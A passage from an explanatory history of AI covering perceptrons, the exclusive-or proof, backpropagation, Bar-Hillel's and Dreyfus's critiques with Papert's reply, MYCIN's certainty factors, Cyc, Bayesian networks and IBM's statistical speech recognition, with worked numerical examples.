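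Selfridge (1959), in *Pandemonium*, argued for having many such parts work in parallel, partly because it is easier to improve a collection of nearly independent modules than a machine in which everything affects everything else. Training would adjust the weights, and the system would also drop features that contributed little and make new ones by varying or combining the useful ones. This plan for learning was well ahead of its time, but it left open how to find good variations among the enormous number possible.

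A year later, in their survey of pattern recognition, Selfridge and the psychologist Ulric Neisser called this the most important unsolved problem. "No current program can generate test features of its own," they wrote, in a passage that Dreyfus quotes. The programs could learn how much weight to give each feature, but their performance was limited by the features their programmers had thought of. Samuel's program had the same problem, since its 38 features came from him. The perceptron used random features instead of hand-picked ones, but the Mark I's trouble with E and O suggests that these could be poor.

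Dreyfus thought even this gloomy assessment was too generous to the machines, because he doubted that features were the real difficulty. He pointed out that a program by Leonard Uhr and Charles Vossler already generated its own features. It made small templates, some of them copied from parts of the images it saw, compared them with the image at many positions, and kept the ones that helped it tell patterns apart. To Dreyfus this was still brute-force enumeration and nothing like human perception. He was right about the method but drew the wrong lesson from it, because convolutional networks, which later transformed computer vision, are also based on small templates that a program applies all over an image and improves from examples.

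### Exclusive-or and *Perceptrons*

Even with unlimited training, there are simple things that a single threshold unit can't do. The standard example is exclusive-or, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. To compute it, the unit's weights and bias would have to satisfy four inequalities:

1. Inputs 0, 0 must give 0, so b ≤ 0.
2. Inputs 1, 0 must give 1, so w₁ + b > 0.
3. Inputs 0, 1 must give 1, so w₂ + b > 0.
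4. Inputs 1, 1 must give 0, so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0.

Adding the second and third inequalities gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0. Since b is zero or negative, w₁ + w₂ + b is at least as large, so it is also above zero. This contradicts the fourth inequality, so no weights work. On a graph of the four input pairs, the unit has to separate the 1s from the 0s with a straight line, and no such line exists for exclusive-or.

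Rosenblatt had already noted in 1962 that a machine whose sensors connect directly to the response unit can't learn every classification, though he left the proof to the reader. His machines had association units between the sensors and the response unit. A single association unit that turns on only when both inputs are on is enough to make exclusive-or possible.

Minsky and Seymour Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) addresses the harder question of what perceptrons with association units can do if each unit is connected to only part of the image. One of its main results is that computing parity (whether the number of points that are on is odd) requires at least one association unit connected to every point in the image. Exclusive-or is parity for an image with two points.

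The proof starts from the fact that parity depends only on how many points are on, not on which ones. If a perceptron computes parity, so does an average of that perceptron over every rearrangement of the points, and the sum in this averaged version depends only on the number of points that are on. If no association unit sees more than k points, the sum is a polynomial in that number, of degree at most k. But the answer has to switch between 0 and 1 as each of the n points comes on, so the polynomial must cross the threshold n times, which requires a degree of at least n. Therefore k must be at least n.

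The book also showed that perceptrons have similar trouble telling whether a figure is in one piece. They can't do it at all if each association unit sees only a small patch of the image. Without that restriction, at least one unit must see a number of points that grows with the size of the image. These results meant that a weighted sum of many simple local measurements would not be enough for vision.

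Minsky and Papert expected that extending the machines to several trained layers would be sterile. They did not show that such networks would fail, and they presented their expectation as a judgement that someone should test. It turned out to be wrong, although they were right about the machines they had analysed.

### Did the book end the research?

The usual account is that Minsky and Papert's 1969 book *Perceptrons* ended early research on neural networks. Communications of the ACM says that Minsky helped Simon and Newell dismantle Rosenblatt's legacy, and that neural networks had vanished from AI textbooks by the 1980s. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran, in a 1996 history of the controversy, argues that the work had already stalled when the book appeared. Researchers didn't know how to train more than one layer, special-purpose hardware was losing out to digital computers, and funding was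 going to symbolic AI. Some of the main groups had changed direction before 1969. Bernard Widrow's group at Stanford had moved to adaptive filters for signals, and the Stanford Research Institute was building Shakey, a robot that planned its actions symbolically.

Rosenblatt's own writing supports the second account. By 1962 he was already complaining of years of controversy, for which he partly blamed newspaper headlines about a robot Frankenstein and the lack of rigour in his own early reports. More importantly, he had tried to train the connections into the association units, with only partial success. It was hard to tell which association units had caused an error, since nobody had specified what they should do.

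He called his procedure "back-propagating error correction". When a response was wrong, the procedure picked at random from the association units that had contributed to the error and adjusted their connections to turn them off. It also turned on some of the inactive units that might have helped. He proved that the procedure would eventually find a solution, if one existed and the weights had limits. In simulations of perceptrons with 20 association units learning to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones, the procedure improved results when each unit had 50 connections but did little when each had four. If it changed connections too often, learning became unstable.

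The best argument for the first account is that the missing method appeared fairly soon and hardly anyone noticed. Paul Werbos described how to train several layers in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard, but by then few people in AI were looking for such a method, and Rosenblatt had died in 1971. The lack of a training method probably explains why progress stopped, and the book helps to explain why so few people tried to restart it. Research on pattern recognition still continued in engineering departments, largely outside what computer scientists called AI.

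### Backpropagation

The method became widely known through *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, a 1986 article in *Nature* by David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams. The method replaces the threshold, which jumps from 0 to 1, with a smooth curve. A unit whose weighted sum is z outputs 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which rises gradually from near 0 to near 1. A small change in a weight, which usually has no effect on the output of a threshold unit, then has a small effect that the program can calculate, so there is no need to guess which units to change.

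Consider a network with two inputs, two units in a middle or "hidden" layer, and one output unit. Suppose it is learning exclusive-or and both inputs are 1, so the right answer is 0. The hidden units currently produce 0.8 and 0.4, and the output unit gives them weights of 1 and −1 and has no bias. Its sum is 0.4 and its output about 0.60. One step of training then goes as follows:

1. **Measure the error at the output.** The output is 0.60 too high. Multiplying this by the slope of the curve at that point, which is 0.60 × (1 − 0.60) = 0.24, gives an error signal of 0.144.
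2. **Pass it back.** Each hidden unit's error signal is the output's signal times the weight that connects them, times the slope of the hidden unit's own curve. For the first this is 0.144 × 1 × 0.16 = 0.023, and for the second 0.144 × (−1) × 0.24 = −0.035.
3. **Adjust every weight.** Each weight changes by its input times the error signal of the unit it leads into, times a small constant, in the direction that reduces the error.

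The weights into the first hidden unit therefore go down slightly, and those into the second go up, so the second will respond more strongly the next time both inputs are on. If the network has more layers, the program repeats the second step for each layer, adding up the signals when a unit feeds several others.

Repeating this over all four input pairs usually leads to a solution. One possible solution is easiest to see with thresholds instead of smooth curves:

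| Inputs | First hidden unit: on if x₁ + x₂ > 0.5 | Second hidden unit: on if x₁ + x₂ > 1.5 | Output: on if first − second > 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first hidden unit computes OR and the second computes AND. The output unit then only has to detect when the first is on and the second is off, which a single threshold unit can do.

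The starting weights have to differ. Rosenblatt had found a small network in which two association units that began with equal weights always received the same corrections, so they could never serve different functions. He concluded that the corrections had to be partly random. Backpropagation has the same problem if all the weights start equal, but random starting weights are enough to fix it, and the corrections can then be deterministic.

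A network trained in this way generates its own features, since nobody tells the hidden units to compute OR and AND. Selfridge and Neisser had said no program could generate its own features. Unlike the perceptron rule, backpropagation is not guaranteed to find a solution when one exists, and it can settle on weights that no small change will improve. According to Communications of the ACM, its first high-profile success was at Bell Labs, where work on reading handwritten digits began in the mid-1980s and led to commercial cheque-reading machines in 1996.

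## Why did critics argue that machines could not translate or see as people do?

Critics argued that translating and seeing depend on knowledge and judgement that nobody could write into a program. In 1960 Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a philosopher who had worked on machine translation, argued that a good translator draws on an unlimited stock of facts about the world. In 1965 Hubert Dreyfus added that people sense what matters in a situation without examining it piece by piece, which he thought no digital computer could do. Both had good evidence about the programs of their day, but their claims about all possible programs went well beyond it.

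### "The box was in the pen"

In June 1952, Bar-Hillel was, by his own account, probably the only person in the world who spent more than half his working time on machine translation. By the end of 1958, the equivalent of 200 to 250 people worked on it full-time, at a cost of about $3 million a year. Many groups aimed for what he called fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT), meaning output as good as an average qualified translator's with no human editing. Bar-Hillel visited nearly all the main American groups, and *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) advised them to give up that aim.

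He set out his main argument in an appendix, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation* (1960). A boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it. The next sentence is "The box was in the pen." Suppose "pen" has only two meanings, a writing tool and an enclosure where small children play. Any reader of English picks the enclosure at once, but Bar-Hillel claimed that "no existing or imaginable program" would enable a computer to do so. His argument has five steps:

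1. Readers choose the playpen because they know that a toy box fits inside a playpen and not inside a writing pen. This is knowledge about the sizes of things, not about English.
2. The surrounding text doesn't give those sizes, and no dictionary or translation program made them available to a computer.
3. Other sentences depend on other facts, so the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
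4. Nobody can supply one, because the number of facts that people know is, in a sense, infinite.
5. A machine will therefore get some sentences wrong, so a service that promises the quality of a qualified translator will need a human editor.

Step 2 was a reply to Warren Weaver, whose 1949 memorandum helped start the field. Weaver had suggested that a reader can work out what a word means by seeing enough of the words on either side of it. Bar-Hillel agreed that this works for intelligent readers, but only because they bring their own knowledge to the text. Nearby words can also mislead. A program that associates "inkstand" with writing would translate "pen" correctly in "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrongly in "The inkstand was in the pen". The statistical program for "bank" described earlier has the same weakness, because it would treat these two sentences as identical.

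When Bar-Hillel put his argument to colleagues, they usually asked why nobody could just give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that people know, in a sense, infinitely many facts. Someone who knows that a room has exactly eight chairs also knows that it has more than five, and fewer than nine, ten, eleven and so on without end. People infer these facts when they need them rather than storing them all.

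Bar-Hillel accepted that a machine might be able to make the same inferences, but he objected that nobody had seriously proposed a way to make it do so in the situations where a person would. The infinity of facts matters less to the argument than it seems to, since one rule of arithmetic covers every fact about the chairs. The harder problem is determining which facts to infer, and when. Macklovitch (1995) similarly argues that the pen example requires knowledge of the usual sizes of pens and boxes, as well as reasoning about what follows when one object is inside another.

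Bar-Hillel had no idea how often such sentences occur, and he was ready to believe that some scientific articles contain none. Step 5 requires only an occasional one, because if the program can't tell which of its sentences are wrong, someone has to check them all.

### Why not choose the likeliest meaning?

Some groups were willing to accept a few errors. Their programs would print the most common translation of an ambiguous word, or apply rules that were right about 95% of the time. Bar-Hillel thought this was a dangerous compromise wherever quality mattered. If the output reads smoothly, readers may not notice that a sentence is wrong, and they may act on it. He wanted the program to offer several translations when it could not resolve an ambiguity and leave the choice to an editor. He wrote that it should never choose on frequency alone, even if the frequencies were reliable.

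Bar-Hillel also doubted that language statistics were worth the time and money researchers spent on them, though his argument did not prove that statistics could never help. He thought the enthusiasm for them was left over from the early 1950s, when many people expected the statistical theory of communication to solve most communication problems. RAND's translation group, for example, distrusted existing grammar books and was deriving the rules of Russian from a growing collection of texts. Bar-Hillel found this wasteful, because the existing grammars and dictionaries already drew on far more text than the group could analyse. "Russian is not Kwakiutl," he wrote, referring to an indigenous language of Canada's Pacific coast.

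Bar-Hillel thought that early progress had also misled people about how much work remained. For a 20-word Russian sentence whose words have two possible English translations each, on average, he put the number of combinations at a few tens of thousands. If a program settles 16 of the words and leaves four with three options each, only 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 81 versions remain. The program has eliminated more than 99% of the combinations and seems nearly finished, but a random choice among the 81 will usually be wrong. Bar-Hillel estimated that existing methods left at least five or six words unsettled in an average sentence from a scientific article, which at three options each means 243 or 729 versions.

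Bar-Hillel called this the "80% fallacy", a term he took from earlier work on vocabulary. People who have done 80% of a job expect the rest to take a quarter of the effort they have already spent. He expected the remainder to take many times that effort, and thought a few per cent would stay "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort".

Bar-Hillel predicted that the group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which was pursuing fully automatic high-quality translation through a complete analysis of grammar and meaning, would be led by this goal to study learning machines. He did not believe that machines unable to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word", would ever consistently translate well, but he did not say whether learning would be enough. Bar-Hillel (1953) had already written that full automation would require storage for trillions of bits (one trillion bits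 is 125 gigabytes), programs that became much more efficient by learning, or some combination of the two.

### What Dreyfus thought programs lacked

Dreyfus's *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* grew out of a talk he gave at RAND in August 1964. Muehlhauser (2016), who reviewed early AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, considers Dreyfus's critique the most substantive of the field's early years. Dreyfus quoted the pen argument at length and used it in a case against AI in general. He saw stagnation in four areas and linked each to something people did that programs did not.

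| Area | What worked | Where he saw it stall | What people do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Games | Checkers | Chess, where the possibilities multiply too fast | Notice what matters without checking everything ("fringe consciousness") |
| Problem solving | Logic exercises and puzzles | Problems that nobody has set out in an orderly form | Tell the essential from the accidental |
| Translation | Word-by-word dictionaries | Choosing meanings and sentence structure from context | Tolerate ambiguity |
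| Pattern recognition | Morse code and some hand-printed letters | Varied and distorted patterns | Combine all three abilities |

Hubert Dreyfus had solid evidence that machine translation was in trouble. Five government agencies had spent about $16 million on it in ten years. Anthony Oettinger, who had built the first mechanical dictionary, called the outlook for fully automatic high-quality translation "grim", and his laboratory at Harvard had stopped its work on Russian.

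Machines that read print were also late. In August 1957 one translation researcher expected a device to read a whole page at a glance within about two years. In his survey, Bar-Hillel estimated about five years. By 1963 Oettinger expected only machines that could read very uniform text, such as typescript. *Pattern Recognition by Machine*, Selfridge and Neisser's 1960 survey in Scientific American, introduced the subject by remarking that computers could think but "still cannot perceive".

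Dreyfus used the term "fringe consciousness" for the way things at the edge of attention affect what a person notices. His example was a chess player who thought aloud for one of Simon and Newell's studies. The player began by noticing that an enemy rook was undefended, and only then worked through possible moves. Simon and Newell assumed that an unconscious search had found the rook. Dreyfus asked why the player would switch to a slow, conscious search before finding the best move if the unconscious one was so fast and accurate. He thought the whole board had drawn the player's eye to the rook.

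Dreyfus's evidence on telling the essential from the accidental came from a planning program by Newell, Shaw and Simon. It solved logic problems by first working out a rough solution that ignored minor changes, such as reordering the symbols. But the researchers had themselves sorted the 12 permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones before the program ran, and Dreyfus thought this sorting was the part that took insight.

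He illustrated tolerance of ambiguity with the phrase "stand near me", which might mean pressing up close when said to a child in a crowd, or standing a mile away when said to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. The phrase stays imprecise even in context, but the listener understands it well enough to do what the speaker wants.

Dreyfus thought that vision needed all three abilities. People recognise a figure that is tilted or has gaps, and still notice the tilt or gaps, so they can't simply be correcting the image and comparing it with a template. They may also fail to recognise a familiar person's eyes through a slit, because the look of the eyes depends on the rest of the face. He contrasted this with brain-injured patients who could identify a triangle only by counting its sides and reasoning that a triangle has three, and who coped very badly with everyday life. He thought programs that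 checked lists of features recognised things in much the same way as these patients.

He then argued that any digital computer would have these problems, because it has to work on separate, explicit pieces of information. Someone betting on a horse race usually considers the horse's age, jockey and past results. But occasionally the result depends on something else, such as whether the horse is allergic to goldenrod or the jockey has just quarrelled with the owner. A machine can never finish checking every fact of this kind, but if it leaves some out, it will sometimes miss the one that matters.

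He saw similar problems in planning and language. A program that plans has to identify which operations are essential, and a second program written to identify them would need the same help. A word's meaning depends on its context, which consists of other words whose meanings are also unsettled. A machine can't start if it has to settle all of them before it can settle any.

Dreyfus agreed with Bar-Hillel that a machine translator would have to learn about the world, but he didn't think learning removed the difficulty. Borrowing an example from Wittgenstein, he imagined a teacher who points at a table and says "brown". The word could refer to the table's colour, size or shape, or it could be the table's name. A child can work out which only by sharing some of the teacher's aims and activities.

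### Papert's reply

Seymour Papert, then working with Minsky at MIT, replied in a long and often insulting memo, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus* (1968). He wrote that his aunt Agatha held the same opinions about machines and gave more honest reasons for them. He also separated three claims that Dreyfus tended to run together: that computers have some limit in principle, that AI research had stagnated, and that the limit lay only slightly beyond what programs could already do. Researchers could ignore the first claim unless someone identified the limit, and Dreyfus's main evidence for where it lay was the stagnation.

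Papert responded to the horse-racing example by arguing that people miss decisive facts too. In his view, Dreyfus had shown only that a machine would sometimes do worse than an intelligent person, as any other intelligent person would. Papert called Dreyfus's reasoning the "superhuman human" fallacy because it holds machines to a standard that no human meets.

He answered the argument about context with a pair of equations:

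x + y = 101

x − y = 99

Adding these equations gives 2x = 200, so x is 100 and y is 1. This routine procedure works even though x depends on y and y depends on x, which by Dreyfus's reasoning would make the equations impossible to solve. Papert thought Dreyfus kept making the mistake of concluding that no procedure existed because he couldn't think of one.

Dreyfus claimed that a computer would never experience the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which arrowheads make two equal lines look unequal. He also claimed that it could not see an outline drawing of a cube first as facing one way and then as facing the other. Papert replied that some existing programs were subject to an illusion in the same direction as the human one, because a program has to examine the space around a line to identify it as a line. He added that a program by Adolfo Guzman, which divided line drawings into solid objects,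 would need only trivial changes to interpret the cube both ways.

The claim of stagnation had also come to look weak. Dreyfus had written in 1965 that no chess program could play even amateur chess. While a later article of his was in press, he played against a program by Richard Greenblatt at MIT and lost decisively. He protested that he had been describing the programs of 1965, not predicting anything. Papert replied that, in that case, the remark was poor evidence that computers were near their limits.

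Dreyfus had contrasted chess with checkers, in which he said a program could explore all possibilities as many as 20 moves deep. Papert pointed out that even with only five options at each move, there would be 5^20, or about 95 trillion, sequences. Exploring them at a million a second would take three years, so checkers differed from chess only in degree.

Papert's most important objection was that Dreyfus had drawn conclusions about all digital computers from small programs on small machines, without asking what a computer with a thousand or a million times the capacity might do. Papert thought that intelligence came largely from having a lot of knowledge and ways to use it, so he expected small projects to fall short. He asked whether a program played bad chess "because it is a computer or because it is an ignorant computer", and Dreyfus's evidence couldn't show which.

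This was a strong reply to the claim that machines could never do this, but it did not show that they would succeed. Papert had no translation program. He conceded that resolving ambiguity in speech, images and text was a serious practical problem, and that he could not show a machine recognising family resemblances between faces as people do. Two equations with two unknowns are easy to solve, but nobody knew how to write the equivalent for a paragraph of Russian. Papert said that almost nothing was known even about the much simpler problem of how fast a computer can find the closest match to an item in a long list.

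### Which machines did the critics mean?

Bar-Hillel wrote in his main text that his argument came close to proving fully automatic high-quality translation (FAHQT) unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether", but in the appendix he called it a dream that would not come true "in the foreseeable future". His reasoning supports the weaker claim much better, because it relies on what the dictionaries, programs and proposals of 1960 could do. The stronger claim also requires that nobody will ever find a way to give a machine the right facts and inferences. He called the idea of doing so "utterly chimerical", but he did not prove it impossible.

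Bar-Hillel had been more careful in a 1953 essay, quoted by Nirenburg (1995), where he limited his claim to machines of the time, which lacked a "semantic organ", and said the situation might change before long. His practical advice didn't depend on the stronger claim either. In *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States*, Bar-Hillel (1959) had called FAHQT an unreasonable aim, which is a judgement about priorities. He wanted sponsors to stop waiting for it and pay for centres where machines and human editors worked together. This was several years before the ALPAC report of 1966 led the American government to cut its funding for the field.

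Dreyfus limited his claim to digital computers. He accepted that the brain processes information and obeys the laws of physics, and that a digital computer could in principle simulate it by solving the equations for its physics and chemistry. But nobody knew the equations, and solving them would take far too long. He concluded that significant progress on everyday language and perception would have to wait for "computers of an entirely different sort", of which the brain was the only known example. He also wrote, however, that only experiments could show how much progress faster machines and better programs would bring. In the meantime, he recommended that people and digital computers work together. In chess, for instance, a player would pick out the interesting part of the board and a computer would work through the moves.

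For support, he turned to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who had spoken in an MIT lecture series in the spring of 1961. Greenberger's *Computers and the World of the Future* (1962) collects the lectures, and Lea's NASA report, *Some Arguments Favoring Non-Conventional Types of Computers*, quotes Shannon's remarks at length. Shannon suggested that efficient machines for pattern recognition and translation "may require a different type of computer". Each function would be spread over many components, so no single component's job would be easy to describe. He knew of very few such devices and thought they would be hard to invent, but he expected the hardware to be available if someone solved the theoretical problem within a few years. Minsky was less convinced that a new kind of machine was necessary, and said nobody could be sure that an ordinary computer such as the IBM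 7090 couldn't solve many of these problems.

Dreyfus overstated Shannon's suggestion. He credited Shannon with seeing that a digital computer, by its nature, cannot cope with ambiguity. In the remarks Lea quotes, Shannon said only that other kinds of machine might do some things more easily.

The difference matters because a general-purpose computer with enough memory can imitate any machine whose workings can be described exactly, though more slowly. The kind of machine Shannon had in mind could therefore be a program on an ordinary digital computer, if someone could work out how to organise it. Rosenblatt's simulated perceptrons were already a small example.

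## How did probability replace hand-written rules?

Probability replaced hand-written rules because it gave programs a sound way to weigh uncertain evidence, and because programs could estimate probabilities from data, without people having to write more rules. The rule-based systems of the 1970s and 1980s gave expert-level advice in narrow subjects, but they combined evidence badly and became hard to maintain. Researchers in expert reasoning and speech recognition adopted probability largely independently, and by the mid-1990s it was a standard approach in both fields.

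### MYCIN's arithmetic

MYCIN, a 1970s expert system from Stanford, recommended antibiotics for blood infections and meningitis. It eventually had about 500 rules that linked findings about a patient to the organisms that might be responsible. Like the Logic Theorist, it worked backward from possible conclusions.

*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared MYCIN's prescriptions with those of doctors at Stanford for ten difficult meningitis cases. Eight outside specialists rated the prescriptions without knowing that a program had written some of them. They found 65% of MYCIN's acceptable, against an average of 55.5% for five Stanford specialists. Ten cases is a small sample, but the program was at least competitive with the people whose knowledge it imitated.

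The rules themselves were rarely certain. MYCIN's builders recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* that the doctors used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to". The builders first planned to attach probabilities to the rules but settled on certainty factors, which run from −1 to 1 and record how much a finding lowers or raises belief in a conclusion. If two rules support the same conclusion with positive factors x and y, then

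combined factor = x + y − xy.

Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 give 0.6 + 0.5 − (0.6 × 0.5) = 0.8. The first rule leaves 0.4 of doubt, and the second removes half of it.

David Heckerman's *The Certainty-Factor Model* explains that this formula assumes the two findings are independent, both when the conclusion is true and when it is false. A positive certainty factor can be read as 1 − 1/λ, where λ is the likelihood ratio, or how many times more probable the finding is if the conclusion is true than if it is false. Factors of 0.6 and 0.5 correspond to ratios of 2.5 and 2. If the findings are independent, the ratios can be multiplied to give 5, which converts back to a factor of 0.8. If the second finding follows automatically from the first, it adds no information, and the factor should stay at 0.6. MYCIN's formula still gives 0.8 because it counts the same evidence twice.

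In Heckerman's example, radio, television and newspaper reports that thousands have died at Chernobyl are strong evidence if the reporters worked separately, but much weaker evidence if they all relied on one telephone interview. The formula for combining certainty factors gives the same result either way. The error also grows as rules accumulate. For example, ten rules with a factor of only 0.2 each combine to 0.89.

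MYCIN's builders knew about several of these problems. In an early version, eight or nine supporting rules could bring a hypothesis to 0.999, but a single contrary rule of 0.8 would then lower it to 0.199, just below the 0.2 cutoff for taking a hypothesis seriously. They changed the formula in about 1977 so that the same evidence gave 0.99.

MYCIN did well anyway because its treatments hardly depended on the certainty factors attached to its rules. In a 1979 experiment, William Clancey and Greg Cooper rounded these factors to a coarser scale and reran ten cases. When they allowed only 0, 0.5 and 1, the list of suspected organisms changed in nine cases, but the treatment changed in only three, since one drug often covers many organisms. MYCIN's success was therefore good evidence for its medical knowledge but very weak evidence for its way of handling uncertainty.

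### The cost of upkeep

Certainty factors undermined the modularity of rules, which was meant to let an expert add one without worrying about the rest. In emails from 1976, MYCIN's developers argued over a set of meningitis rules whose many small factors had to add up to a total just on the right side of the cutoff. One of them, Jan Aikins, wondered whether a doctor in Boston could add a rule without making the system worse.

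Larger systems were hard to maintain even when their rules were certain. XCON, which the Digital Equipment Corporation used to configure computers, had grown to 6,200 rules after seven years. *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME* (Soloway et al., 1987) reports that about half of these rules changed every year. XCON still performed satisfactorily, but it was getting harder to change, and the company was writing a successor in a new language designed for easier maintenance.

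### Cyc

Expert systems needed little common sense because each covered one subject. Douglas Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to write down what everyone knows, such as "You have to be awake to eat" (Lenat, 1995). Such a collection was close to the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel had thought nobody could supply, and Cyc has been the longest attempt to build one by hand. According to *Evaluating CYC* (Davis, 2016), the first plan was to encode the knowledge in 400 sample articles.

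*Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) describes how Cyc's staff looked for places where a writer had relied on the reader's knowledge. In "The horse was led into the barn while its head was still wet", "its" refers to the horse, but it would refer to the barn if "head" were replaced with "roof". Cyc therefore needs the facts that horses have heads and barns have roofs, and the staff would try to generalise each fact, for instance to "animals have heads".

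General rules were a partial answer to Bar-Hillel's point that people know infinitely many facts. Entering a separate statement into Cyc for every pair among 10,000 kinds of living things, such as that moose are not mice, would take about 100 million statements. Cyc's staff loaded the biological classification and added one rule, which was to assume that two groups share no members unless one includes the other.

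Finding the relevant facts quickly was harder. Cyc had a general theorem prover, but it timed out on more than a million queries in a row, and the team quietly switched it off in about 2013. Cyc relies instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, including one that only solves quadratic equations. This fits Lighthill's criticism of general-purpose programs.

In 1986 Lenat estimated that Cyc would need at least 250,000 rules and 1,000 person-years of work, and probably twice that. By 2023 it had taken 2,000 person-years, as he had guessed, but it contained tens of millions of assertions and still wasn't finished. Yuxi Liu (2025), in *Obituary for Cyc*, puts the cost at $200 million, and Cycorp, the company that owns the system, says $100 million went into research in its first decade. Lenat repeatedly predicted that Cyc would start learning for itself by reading once it knew enough, but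 Liu concludes that this breakthrough never came. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years' Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported in 2016 that Cyc's makers considered it ready for practical use after 31 years of work.

In *Doug Lenat, 1950-2023*, Marcus doesn't expect anyone to use Cyc as a replacement for large language models, but he thinks somebody still has to get machines to represent common sense and reason with it. Liu finds no evidence that Cyc has general intelligence and says Cycorp's secrecy made matters worse. That secrecy makes it hard to say exactly why the project fell short, but lack of effort is not a convincing explanation after four decades of steady funding.

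### Bayesian networks

Judea Pearl's 1988 book, *Probabilistic Reasoning in Intelligent Systems*, addressed MYCIN's problem of combining evidence. It builds on Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once its effect has been observed. Suppose 1% of patients have a disease, and a test detects 90% of cases but also gives a false alarm for 5% of healthy people. Then

P(disease | positive) = (0.9 × 0.01) / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99) = 0.009 / 0.0585, or about 15%.

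Most positive results are false alarms because there are 99 healthy people for every sick one. Under Heckerman's interpretation, this test would have a certainty factor of 0.94, since a positive result is 18 times as likely in a sick person as in a healthy one. The certainty factor measures only how far the evidence should shift a belief and does not account for the initial 1% probability of illness.

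A Bayesian network extends this calculation to many variables. It is a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, and each variable has a table of its probabilities given its direct causes. A missing arrow is a claim of independence. In a network for a burglar alarm that earthquakes can also set off, arrows run from "burglary" and "earthquake" to "alarm", and the probability of any combination is

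P(burglary, earthquake, alarm) = P(burglary) × P(earthquake) × P(alarm | burglary, earthquake).

The invented numbers below assume that burglaries and earthquakes each happen on 1% of nights.

| What happened | Nights out of 100,000 | Chance of alarm | Nights with alarm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | 98,010 | 0.1% | 98 |
| Burglary only | 990 | 90% | 891 |
| Earthquake only | 990 | 30% | 297 |
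| Both | 10 | 90% | 9 |

The alarm sounds on 1,295 nights, and there is a burglary on 900 of them, so an alarm raises the probability of a burglary from 1% to about 70%. If the radio then reports an earthquake, only the last two rows remain possible. There is a burglary on 9 of those 306 nights, so the earthquake "explains away" the alarm and the probability of a burglary falls to 3%.

Rules like MYCIN's can't easily reproduce this. The rule "if alarm, then burglary" raises belief in a burglary whenever an alarm becomes more likely, whatever the reason, so news of an earthquake would raise it further. Adding the rule "if earthquake, then probably no burglary" would be wrong on nights without an alarm, when an earthquake doesn't change the chance of a burglary. In the table, burglaries happen on 10 of the 1,000 earthquake nights, which is the usual 1%. To get every case right, a programmer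 would need a separate rule for each combination of observations.

Heckerman's version of the example adds the radio newscast and telephone calls from two neighbours. A full table for these six yes-or-no variables would need 63 probabilities, while the network needs 12. The arrows also suit the way experts think, since doctors find it easier to say how often a disease causes a symptom than how strongly the symptom indicates the disease. MYCIN had required the second kind of estimate.

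The computer scientist Stuart Russell, quoted in Communications of the ACM, compared Pearl's contribution to George Boole's contribution to logic. He said that leading researchers from both the logical and neural-network camps adopted probability within a few years. Russell's 1995 textbook with Peter Norvig aided this shift by giving special attention to probabilistic methods, and it soon became the standard text for undergraduates.

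### Speech recognition at IBM

IBM started a speech recognition group in 1972, partly because it worried that customers would run out of uses for faster computers. Frederick Jelinek, who came for a summer job and ended up running the group, had trained in information theory, the mathematics of sending messages over unreliable lines. Jelinek (2009), in *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT*, recounts how the group treated speech as such a message. The speaker's words W go in at one end, a distorted signal comes out at the other, and the recogniser has to work out what went in. By Bayes' rule, the most probable words are those that maximise

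P(sound | W) × P(W).

This is the noisy-channel formula. The first term measures how well the words fit the sound, and the second, which comes from a language model, measures how likely anyone is to say them. Suppose a noisy recording fits "ship the parks" twice as well as "ship the parts", but "ship the parts" is 500 times as common in business letters. The product of the two terms is then 250 times as large for "ship the parts".

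IBM used hidden Markov models for the first term. The model of a word is a chain of states, roughly one per sound. At each step, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, and produces a symbol that describes a hundredth of a second of sound. The states are called hidden because the recogniser receives only the symbols.

A toy model of the word "no" has two states, N and O. N produces the symbol "n" with probability 0.8 and "o" with 0.2, and it stays or moves on with probability 0.5 each. O produces "o" with probability 0.9 and never goes back. If the recogniser receives "n, o, o", the word may have passed through the states in two ways:

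- N, O, O has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.324.
- N, N, O has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.036.

Together they give P(sound | "no") = 0.36. A state can repeat, so the same model covers fast and slow speakers. A real system used 200 symbols and learned its probabilities from recordings.

For the second term, the group wanted something based on English grammar. Stan Petrick, a linguist helping them, said "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar", but he never did. They settled for trigrams, in which the probability of each word depends only on the two words before it. Such models are called n-grams, after the number of words in each sequence. To estimate the probability that "parts" follows "ship the", the program counts how often it does so in a large body of text and divides by how often "ship the" occurs.

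Many valid three-word sequences never appear in the text. A vocabulary of 5,000 words allows 125 billion trigrams, but the group's largest source contained only 100 million words. It consisted of legal documents that IBM had typed up while defending itself in antitrust cases. As in the "bank" example, the program can't give these missing sequences a probability of zero, so it takes a weighted average of three estimates. Suppose "valves" never follows "ship the", but makes up 0.2% of the words after "the" and 0.05% of all words. With weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, its estimated probability after "ship the" is 0.6 × 0 + 0.3 × 0.002 + 0.1 × 0.0005 = 0.00065.

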